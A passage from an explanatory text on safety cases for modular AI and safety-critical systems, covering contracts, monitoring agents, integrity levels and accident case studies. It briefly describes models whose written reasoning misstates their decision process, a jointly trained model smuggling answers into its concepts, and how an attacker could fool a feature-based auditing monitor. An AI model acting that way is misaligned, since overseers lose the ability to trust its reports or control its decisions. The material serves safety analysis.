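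*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four designs, measured as how much more information the estimated concepts carried about the final answer than the true concepts did. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a probabilistic version 0.108, where zero means no leakage. An energy-based version scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, which means its concepts can't explain the answer either. Each design was trained only once for this comparison, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

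The simplest remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the second function uses it. Younger and older patients with weak kidneys would then get the same dose, perhaps 3 milligrams per hour, which is wrong for both. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* calls this method ad hoc and discusses a more principled one, the information bottleneck, which balances keeping information about a factor against compressing everything else. In this example, the hospital should add age as a second concept, but that works only when someone knows which information is missing.

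Rounding also can't stop the first function from using a wrong label. The function could label an older patient's healthy kidneys as weak because that produces a better dose. Auditors can look for this by comparing the labels with kidney test results. They should repeat the comparison after any joint training, because in Cao and colleagues' experiment such training led one model to put answers into what were supposed to be questions.

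### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the hospital could save this text with each proposal. Suppose the model writes, "I reduced the dose because the kidney test was abnormal." This text is another output of the model, and it isn't guaranteed to describe how the model arrived at the dose. An engineer can check the claim by rerunning the case several times with a normal test result. If the dose stays the same, the stated reason is probably false. If the dose rises, the test result matters, but the model may also have used information it didn't mention.

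Reasoning can also start from wrong facts. In one of Vedadi and colleagues' scenarios, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then explained why an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A supervisor could discover the mistake only by checking the transcript. Written reasoning is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it can't replace the recorded inputs. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that people can rely less on a model's written reasoning to follow what it is doing.

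### A separate auditing agent

Another approach is to examine the model's internal calculations. Jiang, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*, propose a separate auditing agent for mobile networks. It would audit decisions such as handovers, in which the network moves a phone from one cell to another. Under the written standard, the network considers a handover when the neighbouring cell's signal is stronger than the current cell's by a set margin. A checker can confirm that a decision follows this rule, but not that the model used the rule to reach it. A model that had learned to hand over at certain times of day might pass every test until traffic patterns changed.

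The audit has three steps:

1. Engineers turn each rule into a short program that labels situations as true or false, then look for features inside the model that are active when the rule holds.
2. They switch those features off and see whether the related decisions fail, while removing the same number of random features does much less damage.
3. During operation, the auditing agent checks whether the right features are active for each decision, and whether the decision follows them.

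The agent can raise an alarm or block a decision, but it can't make decisions itself. When it blocks a decision, the network falls back on its standard rules, so blocking a good decision by mistake loses only the benefit that the model would have added. If the agent raises a false alarm without blocking anything, someone has to spend time investigating.

Jiang and colleagues tried the first two steps on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, using questions based on recorded signals from 4G networks. When they removed 58 features linked to handovers, accuracy on handover questions fell from 96% to 0%. Removing random features changed it by less than two percentage points. This is strong evidence that the model's correct handover answers depended on those features.

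Removing the features also lowered accuracy on other questions by 8.5 points, so they probably carry information besides the handover rule, much like a leaking concept. The model answered only 59% of the test questions correctly, far below what an operator would need.

Nobody has yet shown that the auditing agent works in a live network. Jiang and colleagues haven't measured how often its alarms would correspond to wrong decisions, or tested whether it could check each decision in time. They also warn that an attacker who knew which features the agent monitored could keep those features active while the model decided on some other basis.

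A hospital that wanted such an agent would need its vendor to reveal the model's internal activity, which is a much bigger request than asking for a version number. The hospital would also need written rules to compare that activity with. It could write a rule for "the kidney test is below 30" and check whether the model took the result into account, but it has no such rule for the right dose.

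## Building a safety case from modules

An auditor can use the dosing assistant's records to see what each part did. Before the hospital installs the system, someone has to argue that the parts will be safe together. It would save a lot of work if each supplier could write its own share of that argument, because replacing the model would then require new evidence only about the new model.

To combine the shares, engineers need a contract for each part. *A Property-Based Proof System for Contract-Based Design* (Cimatti and Tonetta) defines a contract as a description of what a component guarantees if its environment meets given assumptions. Deriving a whole system's properties from such contracts is called assume-guarantee reasoning. The assumptions are necessary because no component works properly in every environment. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example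 of a circuit designed for inputs of 0 or 1. If an input voltage is halfway between them, the circuit's designers can't promise anything about the output.

### Contracts for the dosing assistant

Take the drug from the audit example again, with its limit of 0.1 milligrams per hour for each kilogram of body weight, and suppose that a dose becomes harmful above 0.11. The engineers might write these contracts:

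| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The wristband identifies the patient in the bed | The model and checker receive that patient's record, and the pump receives only doses the checker approved for that patient |
| Model | The record is complete and gives the weight in kilograms | It returns a dose in milligrams per hour, or reports that it can't |
| Checker | The recorded weight is at most 5% above the true weight | It approves only doses up to 0.1 times the recorded weight |

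They also assume that the pump never delivers more than the rate it receives. The pump then delivers only approved doses, and for each of these

dose ≤ 0.1 × recorded weight ≤ 0.1 × 1.05 × true weight = 0.105 × true weight

This is below 0.11, so no patient receives a harmful overdose. The argument doesn't use the model's guarantee, so it would hold even if the model proposed 500 milligrams per hour. The hospital would need that guarantee to argue that patients get useful doses.

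Engineers have to account for every assumption. Sometimes another part guarantees it, as the orchestrator guarantees that the checker receives the right patient's record. If no part guarantees it, the overall claim holds only if the assumption is true. For example, none of the three parts guarantees that the weight in the record is accurate, so the hospital has to.

That condition was false for patient B in the audit example. The recorded weight was 80 kg, so the checker approved 6 milligrams per hour, but the patient weighed 50 kg, and anything above 5.5 was harmful at that weight. All three parts would have met their contracts. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to patients whose recorded weight is nearly right.

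If the hospital can estimate how often each assumption fails, it can still limit the risk:

P(harmful overdose) ≤ P(wrong wristband) + P(recorded weight too high) + P(pump fault)

With probabilities of one in 10,000, one in 200 and one in 10,000, the limit is their sum, 0.0052, or about one patient in 190. Adding the probabilities doesn't require the three failures to be independent. The limit is pessimistic, because a wrong weight does no harm if the model proposes a low dose, but making the weights more accurate would reduce it far more than improving the pump. The limit holds only if the software always meets its guarantees, which someone has to prove or test separately.

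### When two parts rely on each other

In these contracts, the orchestrator can deliver the right record whatever the checker does. But when two parts each assume what the other guarantees, the argument may be circular.

Abadi and Lamport use two small programs to explain the problem. One repeatedly copies the value of *d* into *c*, and the other copies *c* into *d*. Both values start at 0. The first program guarantees that *c* will always be 0, assuming that *d* always is, and the second guarantees that *d* will always be 0, assuming that *c* always is. Together they do keep both values at 0 forever.

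If both contracts say "will eventually be 1" instead of "will always be 0", the combined claim is false. Each program still satisfies its contract, because it would copy a 1 if the other produced one. But neither program produces a 1, so both values stay at 0.

The first argument works because if a claim that something is always true fails, it fails at a particular moment. For either value to change from 0, one program would have to change its value first, breaking its guarantee while its assumption still held. Abadi and Lamport therefore require each guarantee to hold until after the assumption has failed. Both claims are true at the start, and if both have been true so far, each program keeps its own claim true for one more step. This reasoning doesn't apply to a claim that something will eventually happen, because such a claim can't fail at any particular moment.

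The dosing assistant could have the same fault. Suppose the orchestrator must eventually call a pharmacist if the checker eventually gives a verdict, and the checker must eventually give a verdict if a pharmacist eventually supplies a missing weight. Both can wait forever without breaking their contracts, while the patient gets no drug. The hospital can remove this circular dependency by having the orchestrator call a pharmacist after two minutes, whatever the checker does.

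Some circular arguments are valid, and engineers need a rule for identifying them. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby recommends a rule by the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan, which Rushby had already checked with a theorem prover.

### Approving parts before their use is known

Rushby wanted to adapt assume-guarantee reasoning for aircraft, which the authorities certify as a whole. Verification shows that a system works correctly, but certification also has to show that it can't go badly wrong when other things are already going wrong. Its contracts must therefore cover what each part does after another has failed.

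His example is a thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft after landing by directing engine thrust forwards. Its software may normally use sensor data from the engine controller, but the software should also check that the data is recent and intact, and do something safe if it isn't. The reverser's contract therefore needs assumptions and guarantees for normal conditions, and weaker ones for abnormal conditions.

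These weaker guarantees can create what Rushby calls a domino effect. Suppose the dosing model stops responding and the orchestrator keeps sending it requests. The requests fill the log, the checker stops giving verdicts because it can't record them, and the pump switches off. Only the dosing model failed, but each of the other parts made the situation worse.

To prevent this, Rushby puts guarantees on numbered levels, with normal operation at 0 and weaker guarantees at higher numbers. He grades each part's internal faults the same way. A part with an internal fault of level 1 must still deliver guarantees of level 1 or better, provided all its neighbours do. In the dosing assistant, losing the model might weaken the orchestrator's guarantee to "a pharmacist sets the dose", but must not leave nobody setting it. Engineers must also show that each part does its own job safely under every combination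 of faults they have planned for. Rushby proposed this as a method and left its practical application to later work.

Aviation authorities already let engineers reuse arguments informally when Rushby, in *Modular Certification Research Activities*, noted that the US authorities were making this more formal for reusable software components. Guidance on integrated modular avionics, in which several functions share computers, later allowed authorities to accept the shared platform and each application in stages. This reduces repeated work, but the aircraft's manufacturer still has to show that each part's assumptions hold in the new aircraft.

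Carmakers have a similar arrangement under ISO 26262. A supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", such as a brake sensor, before knowing which car will use it. The supplier assumes safety requirements and operating conditions, develops the sensor to meet them, and documents these assumptions for customers. A carmaker then compares the assumptions with the actual car. If the supplier assumed that another part would detect a loss of power, and the car has no such part, someone has to change the car or the sensor.

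A general-purpose language model is also a component whose developers don't know where customers will use it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore leave most of the hazard analysis to application developers, and suggest asking which general claims about the model would help those developers most. A vendor might guarantee the output's format and promise not to change the model without notice, but it could hardly guarantee that the drug doses the model recommends are safe for newborns.

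Safety engineers can record such divisions of work in a modular form of the Goal Structuring Notation, which shows a safety case as a diagram of claims and evidence. One module can rely on a claim that another module supports, without repeating the evidence. The hospital's argument might rely on "the checker approves only doses within the table", while the supplier's module contains the proof and test results. Engineers can also record which claims depend on which assumptions, so they know what to review after a change. But the diagram is unreliable if its claims are wrong or unclear. For example, if the supplier counts a weight as "current" for a year and the hospital counts it for only a week, the two modules will appear compatible when they aren't.

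Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes automating more of this by attaching a machine-readable safety claim to each dataset, model or tool and calculating the claims for the whole system from these. The rules for combining claims need justification as much as the claims do, because one of the suggested rules can overstate a system's accuracy. If two image classifiers are right 80% and 60% of the time under attack, Zhao suggests the lower figure, 60%, as a conservative score for a system in which they vote. But if the system gives an answer only when both agree, it may be right as little as 40% of the time, because the first classifier's errors (20%) and the second's (40%) may not overlap.

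### Splitting an integrity level

ISO 26262 also has a rule for combining redundant parts. Its integrity levels run from A to D, with D the most demanding, and QM means ordinary quality management with no special safety measures. If two sufficiently independent parts can each meet a safety requirement, engineers can split the requirement's level between them:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
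|---|---|
| D | C and A, or B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

If QM counts as 0 and D as 4, the levels in each split add up to the original.

Suppose a car must never brake hard when the road ahead is clear, and this requirement has level D. A learned camera system requests hard braking when it sees an obstacle, and a separate radar checker allows the braking only if radar also detects the obstacle. Either part can prevent unnecessary braking. The engineers could develop both parts to level B, or the checker to level D and the camera system to QM. The second option suits a learned model better because the safety argument then depends mainly on the checker.

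Both options require evidence that the parts are independent. The engineers must look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply or the same error in both specifications, and for ways one part's failure could disable the other. Measuring each part's error rate separately isn't enough, as with the dosing model and its checker.

If the engineers can't show independence, both parts must meet level D. The car may still be safer with two parts than with one, but the second part no longer justifies less rigorous work on the first. This requirement removes the benefit of the split for the learned camera system, because there is no established way to develop such a component to level D. Even after a valid split, the engineers must integrate and test the combined parts at the original level, and the targets for random hardware failures don't change.

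A second copy of the same software is useful when one computer breaks, but it can't justify splitting a level for software errors.

### Ariane 5

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. Their software was almost the same as Ariane 4's. On the first flight, in June 1996, both units stopped working about 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, and the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a calculation that served no purpose during flight.

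The calculation was part of an alignment function, which works out the directions of gravity and north before launch. On Ariane 4, the unit entered flight mode nine seconds before lift-off, and the function kept running for 50 seconds after that. This let engineers restart a countdown that had been stopped in the last few seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the function to keep running, but the engineers left it that way, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

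One result of the calculation depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so this result became too large for the format into which the software converted it. The software did not protect that conversion against such an error. The engineers had found seven variables that could cause one, but protected only four to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They believed that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

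In contract terms, the unit guaranteed correct data on the assumption that the horizontal value stayed within a certain range. That assumption was true for Ariane 4. But it wasn't listed as a restriction on the unit's use, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody reading the specification could have noticed the conflict.

The backup didn't help because it ran the same software and received nearly the same measurements, so the same error stopped both units. The specification also required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The designers were thinking of random hardware faults, for which switching to the other unit is sensible, but here the rule shut down two units with no hardware fault.

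The board believed that a ground test with simulated signals from Ariane 5's trajectory would have revealed the problem. The engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. The board accepted their reasons as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in relying on separate tests of the units, or their use on Ariane 4, as evidence that they were suitable.

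The supplier had built the unit to its specification, so verifying it against that specification would not have been enough. In their 2024 report on dependability, Bloomfield and Rushby add a task they call innocuity, in which engineers must show that any part of a system that doesn't come from its requirements has no unacceptable effect. The alignment function would have been an obvious candidate for this check, because Ariane 5 had no requirement for it after lift-off.

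ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for engineers to identify every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it receives, and compare each one with the restrictions on the equipment's use. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the corrections included turning off alignment after lift-off, keeping the processor running after a fault and testing the units' electronics with real trajectories. A backup with different software might also have saved the rocket, but not if its programmers had made the same assumption about horizontal speed.

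### Separation in guidance on AI

Guidance for AI components also gives credit for separation. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, grades uses of AI by how they can affect a safety function. At usage level D, the AI isn't part of the safety function and can't affect it, because engineers have segregated it and controlled its behaviour. The report also describes designs in which another component supervises the AI or takes over from it. ISO and IEC have since worked on a successor, TS 22440, intended to set requirements rather than only give advice.

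The dosing model might qualify for level D in relation to the function "stop any infusion above the limit". The hospital would have to show that the model can't change the checker, the table of limits or the patient's recorded weight, and can't reach the pump except through the checker. The model would not qualify in relation to a function such as "give enough of the drug", because the dose it proposes directly affects whether the patient gets enough.

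ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, extends the automotive approach to AI in road vehicles. It treats architecture as one source of evidence alongside data, testing and monitoring in use. In its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency similarly asks for evidence about how developers trained and tested the model, and accepts a monitor with a conventional backup as a way to reduce the remaining risk. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been preparing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to fit learned components into the existing system for assigning levels of rigour. In all these approaches, engineers still need evidence that the separation works.

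### A proof that safety does not compose

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together. This may seem to rule out building a safety case from modules.

Spera describes a system by its capabilities, such as reading a record or requesting a dose, and by rules that say which capabilities lead to others. A rule may require several capabilities at once. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), contains A and everything the agents can reach from it by applying the rules repeatedly. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when

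cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

which means that nothing forbidden is within reach.

Three capabilities are enough to prove the theorem. In the dosing assistant, let *u₁* be changing a patient's recorded weight, *u₂* requesting any dose the checker will approve, and *f* giving a harmful dose. The only rule is that *u₁* and *u₂* together lead to *f*. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

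An agent with only the first capability can't give a dose, and an agent with only the second can't exceed the limit for the true weight. Together, they can record 100 kg for a patient who weighs 50 kg and get approval for 10 milligrams per hour. If every rule required only one capability, anything the two agents could reach together, one of them could reach alone, so this couldn't happen.

The theorem is correct, but security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, as Spera acknowledges. Spera presents the contribution as a precise account of them for AI agents. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) shows that the analysis is equivalent to using Datalog, a logical language for rules, so engineers can use Datalog's established algorithms.

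Some of the paper's other results are less reliable. The example contradicts the theorem that each extra capability adds less to the closure as the set grows, because adding *u₂* to an empty set adds one capability, while adding it to {*u₁*} adds two. A set is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but becomes safe when any one capability is removed. By the paper's own definitions, engineers can check this by calculating the closure of the full set, and then again with each capability removed. For ten capabilities that takes 11 quick calculations, yet another theorem states that the check is computationally hard. Finding every minimally unsafe set may still be hard, because there can be a huge number of them.

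The telecoms example in Spera's *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026) also fails. Its billing agent and payment agent are supposed to be safe alone but able to export customers' data together. Under the printed rules, either agent can export the data alone. Mistakes like this are a good reason to have a program calculate the closure.

Spera also examined 900 records of AI agents using several tools and found that 42.6% included a step that required more than one earlier capability. This suggests that such rules are common, but not that dangerous ones are common. Spera's company has a provisional patent on the method. The 42.6% figure depends on an automatic labelling rule that two people checked on a tenth of the records.

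The theorem rules out a safety case that shows only that each part is safe alone. To use the checker's contract, engineers must also justify its assumption that the recorded weight is nearly right, so they need to check who can change it. If an agent that requests doses can also change the weight, directly or through another agent, the assumption is unsupported.

Both capabilities will normally exist somewhere in a hospital, since a nurse must be able to correct a weight. Engineers can instead change how the two combine, for example by making the checker require a matching reading from a bedside scale. In Spera's terms, a harmful dose would then require a third capability, falsifying the scale's reading, which the hospital could withhold from every agent.

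Spera points out that contracts usually cover a fixed set of parts and a property chosen in advance, whereas the closure covers everything a growing set of agents can reach. This helps when agents gain new tools during operation. But if nobody writes down the rule that connects weights with overdoses, the calculation will classify the two agents as safe together.

Contracts can have the same kind of gap. Rushby's *Compositional Assurance* warns of overlooked interfaces, such as interactions through the equipment or process that the components control. Two pumps in a hospital, for example, can interact through the patient's body. Each might deliver a safe dose of a different sedative, with separate checkers that never exchange data, and the patient could still stop breathing because the effects of the drugs add up. Engineers could prevent this by adding to each contract the assumption that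 the patient is receiving no other sedative, but they would have to think of it and assign a component to check it.

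## Accidents caused by how modules interact

Two pumps that each deliver a safe dose can together stop a patient's breathing, even though neither pump has failed. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on independently written programs, has studied accidents of this kind for much of her career and argues that engineers can make every component reliable and still build an unsafe system.

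### Reliable components in an unsafe system

A reliable component does what its specification requires. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* list three ways reliable software can still be unsafe. It may follow a requirement that is dangerous for the system as a whole, as when the orchestrator correctly fetches an outdated weight. The requirements may leave out something that safety depends on, such as a rule that rejects old weights. Or the software may do something beyond its requirements, such as filling a shared disk with debugging messages until the checker can't write to it. Tests against the requirements won't reveal the first two problems and will reveal the third only by luck.

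Many older accident models describe an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) instead treats safety as a problem of control, in a model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Designers state constraints, such as "no patient receives more of the drug than they can tolerate", and controllers have to enforce them. A controller may be a program, a nurse, a hospital manager or a regulator. It sends commands to whatever it controls, receives feedback, and keeps a "process model", which is its current estimate of the controlled system's state.

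On this view, accidents come from inadequate control. For example, nobody may have stated the constraint, a command may not have taken effect, or late feedback may have left a controller acting on wrong information. A broken component can cause any of these. Almost any accident fits this description in hindsight, so the model is useful mainly if it helps engineers find hazards beforehand.

### Perrow's normal accidents

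In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. A tightly coupled system has so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow thought that a system with both properties would eventually have a serious accident that nobody had foreseen, however careful its operators were. He also warned that safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds interactions.

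A dosing assistant for a drug that acts within minutes is tightly coupled. If the same software recommended a daily tablet, a pharmacist would have hours to notice a mistake.

*Beyond Normal Accidents* replies that engineers can prevent whole classes of accident without predicting every one. It recommends removing hazards, reducing unnecessary complexity and decoupling components, in preference to adding redundant ones. For example, connectors that fit together in only one way reduce wiring errors. This is a good answer to Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable, but it largely accepts his explanation of them, since decoupling helps only if coupling is part of the problem. His theory is also hard to test, because he relied on his own judgement to rate each system's complexity and coupling.

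### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent on 3 December 1999. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, explains how the lander could have shut down its engines 40 metres above the ground.

Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the surface. The software had to stop the engines within about 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. But the legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and tests showed that the jolt usually produced a false signal lasting between 5 and 33 milliseconds.

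The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two such readings, and one lasting between 10 and 20 milliseconds might. The software stored the result but couldn't act on it until the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, about a minute later, and nothing cleared the stored value in the meantime. At 40 metres the software would have read the false touchdown and stopped the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

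| Part | What its designers relied on | Why that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Legs and sensors | The software would ignore false signals while the legs unfolded | The software stored them |
| Touchdown detection | Two readings in a row meant a real landing | The false signal could last for two readings |
| Sensor health check | A faulty sensor would still signal contact at 40 metres | The false signal had already ended, so the sensor passed |

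The system requirements barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was near the surface. This requirement didn't mention the false signals it was supposed to guard against, and it was left out of the software specification, which the programmers and testers worked from. Another requirement was that the software start reading the sensors early to keep the processor's workload constant, because sudden changes had caused trouble on earlier missions.

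The engineers had several chances to find the problem. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal, but the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't at the code review two weeks later. In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, so the software didn't receive their signals. The team corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check it, but didn't unfold the legs again. Engineers found the fault only after the loss, when one of them, testing a later lander, pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines stop later in the test. Adding one line of code to reset the stored value fixes the fault.

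The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can confirm this. JPL unfolded the legs of the later lander twice under conditions like those on Mars, and both tests gave false signals that would have stopped the engines. The board considered an early shutdown likely if the lander was still working when its final descent began. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board also found other causes plausible, including a loss of control and ground too difficult for the lander's design.

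### Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both accidents involved MCAS, a flight-control function that automatically lowered the nose when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air seemed too steep. MCAS took that angle from a single sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

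Examined alone, the sensor was an ordinary part that sometimes fails, and MCAS responded correctly to the reading it received. The remaining protection was the crew. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the unwanted movement, and Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface that MCAS controls. But it didn't simulate the false sensor reading, so the pilots in those tests didn't experience the other effects of a faulty sensor.

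In the real accidents, the false reading that activated MCAS also set off several alerts. These included the "stick shaker", which vibrates the pilot's controls to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, as Aerospace America reported. The crews therefore had to diagnose the nose-down movement while dealing with misleading warnings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had allowed manufacturers to make assumptions about pilots' responses without clearly telling the manufacturers how to allow for several alerts at once.

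The crew's response was a safeguard against a false sensor reading, but the false reading also set off several alarms, which made the crew less likely to respond correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots fail to correct MCAS 1% of the time when nothing else is wrong and 20% of the time when several alarms are sounding. An analyst who multiplied the sensor's failure rate by 1% would underestimate the risk by a factor of 20.

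In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), JATR, an international panel of regulators, reviewed the certification. According to Reuters, the panel found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". It also criticised the lack of a unified, top-down evaluation of the function and its safety analyses. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved in overseeing it, to properly assess the certification work Boeing proposed. The panel reported "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who did certification work under the FAA's authorisation.

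### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo, with a human operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did from its recorded data:

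| Seconds before impact | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
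| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected the woman for more than five seconds and reported no sensor failures. But whenever it changed her label, the path predictor stopped using her earlier positions, as if she were a new object. A steady label wouldn't necessarily have helped if it was wrong. The predictor treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. Even when she was labeled a vehicle or bicycle long enough for it to use her earlier positions, it predicted that she would continue along the next lane. It could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if the classifier had kept identifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

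The system didn't recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, and another rule then delayed its response. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the operator took over. It didn't warn the operator when this delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

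Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation from those limits gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres. The car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would still have let the car stop within Uber's limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away. The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. Braking force takes time to build up, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

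The Volvo's own emergency braking was off. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The Volvo's emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

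That left the operator, who was looking down at the centre console until about a second before impact. Her phone was there, streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had used two people in each car until late 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person, who had to watch an automated system that seldom needed help.

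### Whether the modules were to blame

A defender of modular design can describe all three accidents as failures of integration analysis, in which the engineers divided the work sensibly but didn't check carefully enough what passed between the parts. A single opaque system would have had many of the same interactions. If one neural network had controlled Uber's car, the factory brakes could still have been off and the operator could still have been looking at her phone. The NTSB would have found it much harder to explain the crash without the labels and predicted paths. Separate modules also made repairs easier. After the crash, Uber changed its path predictor to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks.

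Critics can answer that organising the analysis by module hid the danger. The people who tested the lander's legs knew about the false signal, but the people who wrote the software did not. Boeing tested the pilots' response to MCAS without the alarms that would accompany a false reading. Uber's engineers designed a predictor that allowed for pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block only if the classifier recognised them, although several of the company's operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. In each case, people had information that would have revealed the problem, but the analysis didn't connect it with the relevant part of the system.

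The critics explain better why people missed these dangers, though the defenders are probably right that merging the components wouldn't have removed them. It's easy to blame any accident of this kind on "a failure of integration analysis" afterwards, but that diagnosis prevents nothing unless somebody has the job, the time and a method for analysing the whole system beforehand. Tests of the assembled system help only if they include the right conditions, as the miswired legs showed. We also can't tell from three accidents how many dangerous interactions engineers found by analysing one module at a time, because those interactions didn't cause crashes.

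The cases give Perrow some support. Several of the decisions that contributed to the accidents were precautions: reading the lander's sensors early kept its processor's workload steady, Uber's one-second delay prevented needless braking, and switching off the Volvo's automatic braking stopped two systems from competing for control. But once people understood these problems, the technical remedies were fairly ordinary. Uber changed the frequency of its radars, worked with Volvo on which system should take priority, and left the Volvo's automatic braking on. This fits the reply to Perrow, though switching off one system to prevent an interaction can also remove a layer of protection.

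### Control loops in the dosing assistant

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis method that Leveson based on STAMP. Leveson and Thomas explain that analysts use it to look for unsafe interactions between components as well as component failures. The hospital could apply STPA's four steps to the dosing assistant before anyone writes code.

The analysts start with the losses and hazards. Here, the patient may receive too much of the drug or go without it. They then draw the control structure, which shows what each person or component can command and what feedback it receives. The dosing assistant sets the pump's rate and gets information about the patient from the record and blood tests. A nurse can pause the pump, and gets feedback by watching the patient and hearing the alarms. The pharmacy sets the limits and sees the cases that the orchestrator refers to it.

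In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities to consider. For the command "set the pump to a new rate", they might write:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The patient's kidneys worsen but the rate stays the same | Too much drug |
| Someone gives it when it is unsafe | The assistant raises a rate that was already right | Too much drug |
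| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The rate rises for a weaker solution before the nurse has replaced the stronger one | Too much drug |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | A low fallback rate continues all night | Too little drug |

The last step is to ask how each of these could happen. For the second row, suppose a patient is receiving 5 milligrams per hour, the right dose. A nurse pauses the pump for an hour during a scan, as hospital procedure allows, but the record still shows 5. A blood test afterwards finds too little of the drug, so the model calculates that this patient needs more than 5 and proposes 7. The checker approves it because the limit for the patient's weight is 8. The nurse restarts the pump, and the patient, who is more sensitive to the drug than most people of that weight, receives too much.

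No module failed in this example. The pump paused when the nurse told it to, the blood test was accurate, and the checker applied its limit. But the dosing assistant acted on a wrong estimate of how much of the drug the patient had received. The analysts could add a requirement that the pump report the amount it has actually delivered, and that the assistant not interpret a blood test without that figure.

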